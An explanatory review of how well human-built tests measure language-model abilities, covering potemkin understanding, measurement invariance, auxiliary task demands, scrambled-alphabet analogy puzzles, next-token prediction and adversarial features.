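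They then conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if M = H, where M is the set of interpretations that models might have. This is true, but the condition is stronger than necessary. However much M and H differ, a keystone works for models as long as no interpretation in M agrees with f* on the whole keystone but differs from it elsewhere.

For example, suppose the examiner in the haiku table drops the definition and asks only about the 5-8-5 poem. Both mistaken people accept it as a haiku, so this question is a keystone too. The model also accepts it and fails, even though no person would give its pattern of answers. The same exam board could therefore have one question that works for this model and another that doesn't. A model's strange mistakes are a problem for an exam only if the model can make them and still pass. Mancoridis and colleagues rely on this weaker condition when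 they say that keystones work under a "no potemkins" assumption.

### Can models use the concepts they can define?

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They treated a correct definition as the keystone and then gave the models three kinds of task. In classification, the model had to say whether something was an example of the concept. In generation, it had to produce an example that met extra requirements. In editing, it had to change a text to make it an example or stop it from being one.

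The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Classification tasks are yes-or-no questions, so a model that guesses will be wrong half the time. The researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that guessing would score 1. They also doubled it in a separate automated test, but not for generation or editing.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
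|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |
| Automated test | 0.62 | 31% (model disagreed with the expected grade) |

For the automated test, the researchers took questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam-style questions. Whenever a model answered one correctly, they asked it to write five more questions on the same concept, answer them, and grade its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered "third cousins", and marked that answer wrong. The researchers conclude that the model has misunderstood something whether the mistake is in the answer or in the grading. They also conclude that the true rate of misunderstanding must be at least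 as high as the one they measured, because the procedure misses every wrong answer that the model accepts.

It is less clear that 0.62 is a lower bound on misunderstanding. The model also had to write a version of each answer with a subtle error, and the researchers counted a potemkin if the model later graded that version as correct. If the model had failed to introduce an error, that grade was right, but the procedure still counted it as a potemkin. The procedure also counts ordinary slips. A person who understands what a cousin is might still get the question about the two great-grandfathers wrong on a first attempt.

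*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the LessWrong forum, also objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are, though the post also halves the generation and editing figures, which nobody had doubled. It points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers didn't give the tasks to any people.

The missing human comparison matters most, because the framework depends on what people would do. A wrong answer is a potemkin only if the model has passed a keystone, and a definition is a keystone only if everybody who can give it can also use the concept. If economics students who can define strict dominance still misjudge a fifth of the examples, then defining it isn't a keystone, and the experiment has shown that definitions are weak evidence of understanding in anyone. Mancoridis and colleagues reply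 that some of the models' failures are ones that a person who understood the concept would never make. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. The examples they print are convincing, but we can't tell from them what share of the 40% is like that.

They also tried a more demanding keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. This helped only a little. However, they counted a model as understanding the concept only if it then got ten more questions right, and a model that is right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

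Results also varied widely between tasks, which the overall rates don't show. On the psychological biases, models had to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the answer key was the majority view of three psychologists. Models got between 31% and 41% of these wrong, though some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements about a stranger's post. In game theory, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the examples. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task, but each model had at most nine, and the extra requirements were fiddly. One was to write a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing).

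The researchers also tested consistency by asking each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showing it the same text in a separate conversation and asking which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so 1.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less than a third as often as its non-reasoning relative, DeepSeek-V3. So these contradictions were already much rarer in the reasoning models of early 2025. Reasoning did not have the same effect on the automated test, where o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. The two tests require different skills, and recognising your own example of a slant rhyme is probably easier than spotting a subtle error in an answer.

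These models are all old now, but researchers in 2026 have found similar gaps in other subjects. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) looks at stories in which a character does or doesn't know something. On a test called SimpleToM, a Llama model identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time, but it was right only 27.5% of the time on applied questions, which asked it to predict or judge the character's behaviour. Across the models on this test, the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points. On a second test, OpenToM, it never exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better on the applied questions. The gap evidently depends a lot on the model and the questions.

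*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models know software engineering terms well and notice when someone uses one in the wrong context, but can't reliably tell whether a definition is right when all the words in it belong to the right topic. They also have trouble noticing when part of a definition is missing. An exam that only asked models to write definitions would not reveal these weaknesses, because writing a good definition and checking a bad one are separate tasks.

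*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that a model's answer comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some much more reliable than others. It compares the model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group, so that the jury reaches a verdict although no juror understood the whole case. In people, the abilities to explain something, predict it and reason about it usually go together, so it is reasonable to infer one from another. In a model, one set of mechanisms might produce a definition and a different set might judge an example. On this view, a model that defines a concept correctly and then misjudges an example doesn't necessarily lack understanding. Sound mechanisms may have produced the definition and then been overridden by worse ones on the next question. Whether or not the understanding was real, an examiner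 can't infer from a correct definition that the model will judge examples correctly.

### Does a test measure the same thing in a model?

Mancoridis and colleagues ask whether passing an exam guarantees understanding of a concept. Psychologists who design tests face a related statistical problem. Before using a test on a new group of people, such as speakers of another language, they have to check whether the same answers still indicate the same underlying ability or trait. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models.

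A simple version of the measurement model is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on question i, and ξ is the hidden trait the test is supposed to measure, such as extraversion or skill at algebra. The baseline αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is random noise. The factor loading λᵢ is how much the score tends to rise when the trait rises by one unit. If a question's loading is zero, you can't learn anything about the trait from people's scores on it, however high they are.

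Measurement invariance holds if two test-takers with the same ξ have the same chance of getting each possible score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of scores, y is any level of the trait, and g is the group. If invariance fails, equal scores don't have to mean equal ability.

Memorisation can easily make it fail. Suppose an algebra problem and its solution appear many times in a model's training data. Among students, those who are better at algebra are more likely to solve the problem, so λ is large. The model can recite the solution whether its algebra is good or bad, so for models like this one α is high and λ is close to zero. Fifty such questions would produce an excellent total score that contains almost no information about the model's algebra.

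Sühr and colleagues tested invariance on a personality questionnaire, in which people rate how well statements describe them. One statement, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", should reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 when GPT-4 answered the questionnaire a hundred times. The scores are standardised, so squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

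This comparison has a weakness, which the researchers partly acknowledge. The human figure describes differences between 470 people, while the model figure describes differences between a hundred runs of one model. If you asked one person the same questions a hundred times, most of the variation would be noise, and the loading might also be low. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time. So the result shows that nobody can interpret this questionnaire in the usual way when a single model takes it repeatedly, but not how much models differ from one another in traits like open-mindedness.

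Personality questionnaires provide a simpler example of a human-looking score that means very little. They often include pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "is talkative" and "is quiet", and the scorer reverses the score for the second. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything. It gets 4 for the first statement and 6 − 4 = 2 for the second, for an average of 3. Human averages on one such questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a model that ignores the statements can still score much like a typical person.

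Such scores may not predict what a model does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and then tasks in which those attitudes might show. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised people on moral dilemmas. Their questionnaire scores didn't match what they did in the tasks. In some comparisons, models that gave less sexist or racist answers tended to show more of that bias in the tasks. This was despite the scores on different questionnaires being related to one another much as they are in people, which might have suggested that the tests were working.

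An attitude questionnaire is easier to fake than an exam in, say, algebra, because the respondent only has to know which answer sounds better, rather than which is correct. Jung and colleagues therefore give good reason to distrust models' answers about their own attitudes, but weaker reason to distrust their exam results.

### Tests built for models, and what exams can still predict

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop interpreting scores on human tests as measurements of human traits, and to build tests for AI systems from the beginning. They describe the procedure that psychologists already use:

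1. Decide which behaviour the test should explain or predict.
2. Propose the hidden traits that might account for differences in that behaviour.
3. Write questions whose answers should depend on those traits.
4. Give the questions to a sample from the population that the test is for.
5. Estimate the loadings, drop or rewrite the questions that don't work, and check the result on data that played no part in choosing them.
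6. Use the scores to predict new behaviour in the same population.

Every step of building a test for models is harder than it sounds. Nobody has settled whether a model is more like one person or a whole population, since a different prompt can make it answer like a different person. It is also hard to define a representative sample. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were modified versions of the same few originals, so the number of distinct models was much smaller. Developers may also replace the models in the sample before researchers finish calibrating the test. The traits worth measuring may not be human ones, either. Anxiety might be meaningless for a model, and a difference that nobody would think to measure in people might matter.

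AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists who test people. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times without it remembering the earlier attempts. They can also change the order of the answer options to see whether the model's choice changes, or give several models the same extra training before a test so that none has had more practice than the others.

A user of AI might reply that none of this is necessary. Someone choosing between two models for legal research doesn't need to know whether a bar exam measures the same trait in models as in law graduates. They only need the higher-scoring model to do better work, and they can check whether it does.

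Sühr and colleagues accept much of this reply. They cite a 2019 study by Recht and others, who built new versions of two well-known image-recognition tests by following the original instructions. Models' accuracy changed, but the models that did best on the old tests also tended to do best on the new ones. Many later studies have found similarly stable rankings. So a test can be good for ranking models even if nobody knows what it measures.

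The ranking doesn't show that a model which passes an exam can do what a person who passes it can do. Sühr and colleagues point out that rankings are reliable only among models with the same training data, and people and models have very different training. They mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming penalised for citing cases that an AI system had made up. People who pass the bar exam almost never invent cases, so the exam doesn't need to check for it. Its designers left out abilities that every person who could pass would already have, which is the same difficulty Mancoridis and colleagues describe with keystones.

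How much an exam score predicts therefore has to be measured for each use. A human exam may be adequate for choosing among similar models, but it leaves out much of what a user needs to know to decide whether to let a model work unsupervised.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Asking for the reasoning behind a correct answer can help show whether it came from the intended ability. Mitchell and her colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle tests one basic concept, such as inside and outside or horizontal and vertical. They gave the puzzles to people and to three reasoning models (o3, Claude and Gemini), and asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words.

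When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the rest of their correct answers, the models gave either a rule that didn't fit the examples or one that fitted them without using the intended concept.

In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Claude gave much the same rule as people did. o3's rule ignored orientation and did not fit the examples, but happened to produce the right grid. The models received each grid as a table of digits that stood for colours, such as 8 for light blue, and Gemini based its rule on the digits' numerical values. That rule fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid. People saw colours instead of digits, so they could not have made this mistake.

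These figures could change which of two test-takers looks better. Suppose a model gets 80% of the puzzles right and a person gets 70%. If the percentages above apply, the model gets both the grid and the intended rule right on 56% of the puzzles (0.8 × 0.7), and the person does so on 63% (0.7 × 0.9). Mitchell and her colleagues conclude that accuracy alone may overestimate how well models reason with abstract concepts.

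But an unintended rule isn't always a sign of poor understanding. Several rules can fit three or four examples, and the intended one is just the one the puzzle's designer had in mind. A solver that receives only digits has less reason than a person to treat them as labels rather than quantities. Rules that contradict the examples are better evidence of failure, because they are wrong whatever concepts the solver uses.

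All of this also depends on whether the stated rule reflected how the model produced the grid. The researchers think it did, because the rule almost always described the model's grid, even when the grid was wrong. But the model might have found the grid some other way and then made up a rule to fit it. Mitchell herself calls stated rules only a first approximation to the mechanism. A stricter check would be to test the model, for each rule it stated, on a new grid where that rule and the intended one give different results, and see which result the model produces.

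## When does a failed test hide an ability?

A student who knows the material can fail an exam because of nerves, so one bad result is weak evidence of ignorance. Researchers who test language models often overlook this. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that the field regularly warns against inferring competence from a good score, but hardly ever against inferring incompetence from a bad one. They suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid seeing human traits in machines.

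They use the term auxiliary oversight for the assumption that a model which fails a test of some ability must lack that ability. They count this as an anthropocentric bias because people who make the assumption judge a non-human system by human standards without a reason to think those standards apply. These people overlook auxiliary factors, which can cause a failure without being part of the ability. In language models, these factors include irrelevant task demands, limits on how much computation the model can do before it answers, and interference from a competing mechanism. They also describe a bias against mechanisms that succeed in a non-human way.

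### Asking a model about grammar

One way to test whether a language model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", numbered 1 and 2, and ask which sentence is better. To answer, the model has to track agreement, but it also has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and connect its choice with a number.

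The other way is to use the probabilities that the model computes anyway. Multiplying the probabilities of the words, each given the words before it, gives the probability of the whole sentence:

P(every child has studied) = P(every) × P(child | every) × P(has | every child) × P(studied | every child has)

You do the same for the sentence with "have", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

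Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models on 735 pairs of sentences, both by reading the models' probabilities and by asking them questions. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave better results. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answers to questions about language are not conclusive evidence that it has failed to learn the rule.

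In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked which models such demands hinder most. They took the idea from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, long before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Demands like this hinder the youngest children most, and Hu and Frank expected the same of the weakest models.

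They tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion weights, none of which had extra training to follow instructions. To compare models, they calculated a "demand gap":

gap = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[b / (1 − b)]

Here a is the share of items a model gets right with the less demanding method, and b is the share with the more demanding one. For example, a small model that gets 80% right when judged by its probabilities and 55% right when asked has a gap of about 1.2. A larger model that gets 90% and 85% has a gap of about 0.5.

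On grammar, the gap tended to shrink as models grew. It stayed fairly flat in two of the five model families, where models of every size did little better than guessing when asked. Hu and Frank also tested one model on word prediction and number puzzles at ten points during its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They compared writing an answer with choosing between two answers, using trick questions. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. In the easier version, a model passed if it gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3. A model that can't solve the problem would pass about half the time but would almost never write "$1.50" by luck, so it would have a large demand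 gap without any hidden ability. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because both methods offer two options, so guessing scores 50% either way.

The purpose of a test determines whether answering a question about grammar is an irrelevant demand. A linguist studying what the model has learned about agreement can ignore its trouble with the question, but a teacher who wants it to correct essays can't, because correcting essays requires identifying the ungrammatical sentences.

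### Too little computation, or a competing mechanism

The linguist Roni Katzir doubts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. As Hu and Levy explain his argument, a person who has trouble with a long sentence can understand it with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long anyone waits, so any failure must reflect a lack of competence.

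Katzir is right about a single pass through the model's layers, which involves a fixed amount of computation. But a model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes, because each word it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of the usual design can't solve many step-by-step problems in one pass. A test that makes such a model answer immediately can therefore hide an ability the model would show if it could write out the steps.

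Written steps might help for some other reason, so a clearer example is Huginn, an experimental model that Geiping and others described in 2025. The user can choose how many times Huginn repeats part of its internal computation before it produces a word. One of its test items closely resembles the trophy and the suitcase: someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds, Huginn ranked "jars" higher, but after more rounds it ranked "glow sticks" higher, which is correct. One correct answer could be luck, but Huginn's scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with the number of rounds. Its weights stayed the same, so the additional rounds can't have taught it anything.

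Interference is harder to notice from outside. In 2022 Nanda and others trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The network first memorised the sums in its training data, then developed a general method that worked for any sum. For a while it still did badly on new sums because the memorised answers interfered with the method. It improved once further training had removed those answers. Anyone who tested the network during this period would have wrongly concluded that it had only memorised. The researchers could tell that it had also developed the method because they had examined its internal computations.

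### Giving people and models the same preparation

Auxiliary demands cause particular trouble when people and models take the same test under different conditions. In 2022 Lakretz and others tested people and models on sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." Here "holds" has to agree with "man", although "cabinets" is closer, and "are" has to agree with "keys", eight words back. People did better than the models on the difficult sentences.

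Andrew Lampinen noticed in 2023 that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received the sentences with no preparation. When he repeated the test with a few worked examples in the prompt, the human advantage disappeared. The models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen. A few examples can sometimes teach a model something new, but they are unlikely to teach it verb agreement across nested clauses from scratch. Even if they did, the comparison would still be fair, because the people had practised too.

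In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone proposed three ways to make such comparisons fair. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or adapt the task to each group.

In 2022, Hahn and others gave a language model something like human limits by degrading its record of the earlier words in a sentence. The model then processed complicated nested sentences much as people do, which suggests that limited memory accounts for some of the human difficulty. Showing people the sentences in Lakretz's experiment without instructions, practice or feedback would give them a machine's limits. This would make the conditions more equal, but a confused person might fail for reasons unrelated to grammar.

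Lampinen adapted the task separately for people and models, since a prompt with examples does for a model roughly what a training session does for a person. Similarly, a researcher studying word prediction could measure how quickly people react to a word and how much probability a model assigns to it. This is often the most sensible approach, but it relies on the researcher's judgement that two different procedures are equally demanding.

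### The scrambled alphabet

Much of the argument about failed tests has centred on letter puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet. People solved these about as well as puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, but GPT models did worse on them. Lewis and Mitchell devised the puzzles in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024) to test the claims that Webb, Holyoak and Lu had made about GPT-3 in 2023. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet and printed the new order above each puzzle. Across all versions, people got 75% right and GPT-4 got 45%.

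Lewis and Mitchell considered that the models might not follow the new letter order. To check, they asked which letter came before or after a given letter, and GPT-4 was nearly always right.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the puzzles also test counting. They argued that solvers must convert each letter into its position in the scrambled alphabet, and that language models were known to be bad at counting items in a list. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to find the positions. In some puzzles the letters moved one step along the alphabet, and in others two steps, as when "abcd" becomes "abcf". With code, GPT-4 got 40 out of 60 right in the one-step set and 30 out of 60 in the two-step set, which was statistically no different from people. Without code, it did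 significantly worse.

However, this experiment removed two obstacles at once. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code got no such instruction and usually reasoned at length. The improvement could have come from the code, the additional reasoning or both. One group of errors does suggest that counting was an obstacle. When GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a two-step jump, it solved one puzzle out of ten, the only one in which it used code to measure the jump.

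In a longer paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell denied that the puzzles require counting. A solver can see which letter follows "b" in a scrambled alphabet without knowing that "b" is the sixth letter. They also pointed out that code helped less when the solver had to sort a sequence or repair a faulty one. GPT-4 with code solved 19 of the 20 puzzles about replacing a letter with a later one, but only 6 of the 20 sorting puzzles and none of the 20 repairs.

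Many of those wrong answers were defensible, though. Suppose "adcbe" changes to "abcde". The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Applied to "mjkli", sorting gives "ijklm" and swapping gives "mlkji". By Webb and colleagues' count, 16 of GPT-4's 20 wrong answers on problems like this followed an unintended rule that fitted the example. Those 16 answers don't show that GPT-4 failed to count or to reason by analogy.

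Lewis and Mitchell's longer paper also included a test in which trouble with counting is a less likely explanation for failure. The solver sees a grid of digits with one missing and works out the pattern. When the researchers moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's scores rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's score, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the drop. But a gap in the corner is easier for a language model in one way, because the missing digit comes next in the text. Filling a gap in the middle requires the model to produce a digit that belongs earlier, which could also be an auxiliary demand.

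Looking inside a model has not yet settled whether a failed test hides an ability. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) searched Llama-3.1 70B for a representation of "next" shared between letter puzzles and other tasks. If the model had one, its representations should have become gradually less similar as the alphabet became more scrambled. They didn't, but differences between the tasks might explain that.

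Both sides published their papers in journals in 2025. Webb and colleagues kept their title, while Lewis and Mitchell narrowed theirs to *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*. Most recently, in November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi gave Webb and colleagues' puzzles to five newer models (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*).

| Model | One-step puzzles | Two-step puzzles |
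|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the people in Webb and colleagues' study, who got 51.5% of the two-step puzzles right. GPT-5.4 also solved nearly all the repairs, which GPT-4 had failed even with code. After these results, it is hard to argue that language models in general can't cope with a scrambled alphabet. But the puzzles were already public and all used the same alphabet, so some models may have seen them in training. Long and colleagues also don't report whether the models could run code.

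These scores don't explain why GPT-4 failed, because the newer models probably both count and reason better. Comparing the same model at different reasoning settings is more informative. On the one-step puzzles, GPT-5.4 made 64 errors in 600 at its low reasoning setting and 5 at its high setting, so nearly all of the 64 errors came from too little reasoning rather than a missing ability. The weaker models' low scores are more ambiguous. Qwen solved only 3% of the two-step repairs, but Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer and didn't check how many of the rejected answers followed a different valid rule.

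The human score of 51.5% also shows that we shouldn't assume people find such tests easy. Lewis and Mitchell's participants got only 26% of the most complicated puzzles right. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of defining mental abilities in human terms and then exaggerating how well people exercise them. If reasoning by analogy required near-perfect scores on scrambled alphabets, most people couldn't do it. Researchers can guard against this exaggeration by testing people on the same items, as both sides did here.

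### Could any failure be excused this way?

The main objection to this is that someone determined to defend a model can always excuse its failures. If the model fails an algebra test, perhaps the wording confused it, or it needed more time, or another mechanism interfered. If no result could count against the model, calling it competent would be uninformative.

Millière and Rathkopf's criterion rules out many excuses for failure. A cause of failure is auxiliary only if it lies outside the parts and operations that explain the system's success when it succeeds. If a student fails a French translation, a pen running out is a good excuse but a poor vocabulary isn't, because knowing the words is part of what explains a good translation. In the modular addition network, the memorised answers were auxiliary because the general method worked without them.

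The criterion is harder to apply when people disagree about what the ability includes. Webb and colleagues treat keeping track of positions in a new alphabet as separate from analogy. Lewis and Mitchell think the puzzles were meant to test whether a solver grasps what "next" means in an unfamiliar order. More data will not resolve that part of their dispute until they agree on what they are measuring.

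Once researchers have agreed on that, they can turn the criterion into a procedure:

1. Say which demand is to blame, and predict which items it should affect and which it should leave alone.
2. Remove that demand, changing nothing else.
3. Check that the change doesn't supply the answer. A system known to lack the ability should still fail.
4. See whether the ability appears where the prediction said it would.

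Hu and Frank's grammar experiment follows most of this procedure. They predicted that asking a question would hurt small models' performance most, removed the question, and found roughly the pattern they expected. The trick questions about prices fail the third step, because a model that can't solve them would still pass half the time.

The code experiment has trouble with the second step, because GPT-4 was also free to reason at length. It arguably has trouble with the third too, because converting letters to positions turns a puzzle about a strange alphabet into one about 5, 6, 7, 8, a very familiar sequence. If GPT-4 struggled because it relied on familiar sequences, the code avoided the problem by giving it one.

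A better test would give the model a list of which letter follows each letter in the scrambled alphabet, and let it reason for the same length of time with and without the list. With the list, the model would no longer have to find its place in the alphabet, but it would still have to work out the rule and apply it to an unfamiliar order. If finding its place was the obstacle, the list should help most with puzzles about the next letter and make little difference with the ordinary alphabet. If the model still fails, its defenders can suggest another obstacle, but the failure counts as evidence against the ability until they predict that obstacle's effects and remove it too.

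## Which machine abilities do human-built tests leave out?

Even a badly designed test of analogy is an attempt to measure analogy, but no score will reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Human-built tests can leave out an ability because of their questions, their answer key or their maximum score.

People tend to write test questions about things people do. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Ernest Davis mentions a vocational test in which people see a machine part and choose its side view from a set of pictures. It would be unreasonable to make people draw the side view, but drawing it might be easier for a computer than recognising it. People are also unlikely to write questions about patterns they have not found or could not find, and Davis notes that machine learning generally finds patterns of this kind.

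A test's answer key can contain only answers that people can check or agree on. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reviewed models' apparent errors on popular benchmarks by hand. On most of the benchmarks, the majority of these errors came from wrong labels or bad questions. On one, models averaged 56.2 errors by the original key and 9.9 after the corrections. People could find and fix those mistakes, but when nobody knows the right answer, a machine that gives it gets no credit. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites two analyses arguing that answer keys for hard questions become unaffordable or impossible to produce once models surpass the people who write the keys.

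A test with a maximum score can't distinguish a system that can only just answer every question from one that could have answered much harder questions, because both score 100%. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that models had reached at least 80% on 27 of 52 benchmarks, including nearly all those released before 2025. Harder questions raise the limit only as far as the question writers' own ability allows, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that writing them takes people who work near the limit of human ability in the subject.

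### Predicting the next token

Language models spend most of their training predicting the next token, a skill that school exams don't test. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which players worked through a passage from a web page, guessing each token and then seeing the correct one. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored only 26% to 32%.

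Some of the gap may arise because people aren't used to working with tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people saw two candidate tokens and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. People again did worse than small models, though some found the scoring hard to follow, and most people have little practice giving precise probabilities.

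GPT-2, a small model, predicted the next word better than people did, but people still wrote more coherent text. A writer needs only one reasonable next word, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns that the models' advantage in prediction may partly reflect how much general knowledge they store, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

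Evidence from reading supports the point about knowledge. People slow down at words they don't expect, so psychologists use models' word probabilities to explain reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that models that predicted words better used to match human reading times more closely, but studies since about 2022 have found that they match them less closely. A model expects "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't know he was born there. An English-speaking child meets at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model can also recall exact words from many pages earlier.

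This example also shows how an answer key can hide an ability. Psychologists traditionally measured how predictable a word was by asking people to complete the sentence. If most people wrote "Memphis", an examiner who used the most common completion as the key would mark the model's correct answer wrong.

### Image patterns that look like noise

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model go wrong, often an image changed so slightly that people can't see the difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) suggested that these errors arise because classifiers use real patterns in images that people don't notice. Many researchers had regarded the errors as malfunctions.

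They define a feature f as anything that assigns a number to an image x, such as how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to be high for one class and low for the other:

E[y × f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robust if this remains true when an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to every image:

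E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. To find out whether such features are enough to classify ordinary images, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary labelled photographs.
2. Take each training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
3. Alter the photograph very slightly until the classifier calls it a cat. People still see a dog.
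4. Label the altered photograph "cat".
5. Train a new classifier only on these altered photographs and their new labels.
6. Test it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In one version they chose the targets at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a "cat".

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
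| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the most convincing result, although its scores are lower. A classifier that had learned from the visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats, and would score below the 10% expected from guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes. The trained classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something about real cats from the faint changes made to pictures of dogs, even though a person checking the training labels would have marked every one wrong.

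Later work makes using these features look less like a general visual ability. Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that non-robust features lost much of their usefulness in networks trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. Robust features remained useful, so the researchers regard the non-robust ones as shortcuts tied to one kind of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial images that use real patterns in the data from those that exploit a blind spot in one network's weights.

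Language models can also use text that looks like noise. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of a passage, added exclamation marks, and repeatedly swapped tokens until two small models could reconstruct the original. A sentence about starfish became a jumble of code fragments, foreign words and the occasional "starfish". They then asked five other models questions about the garbled passages.

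| Version of the passage | Questions about invented facts | Simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words and exclamation marks only | 54% | 27% |

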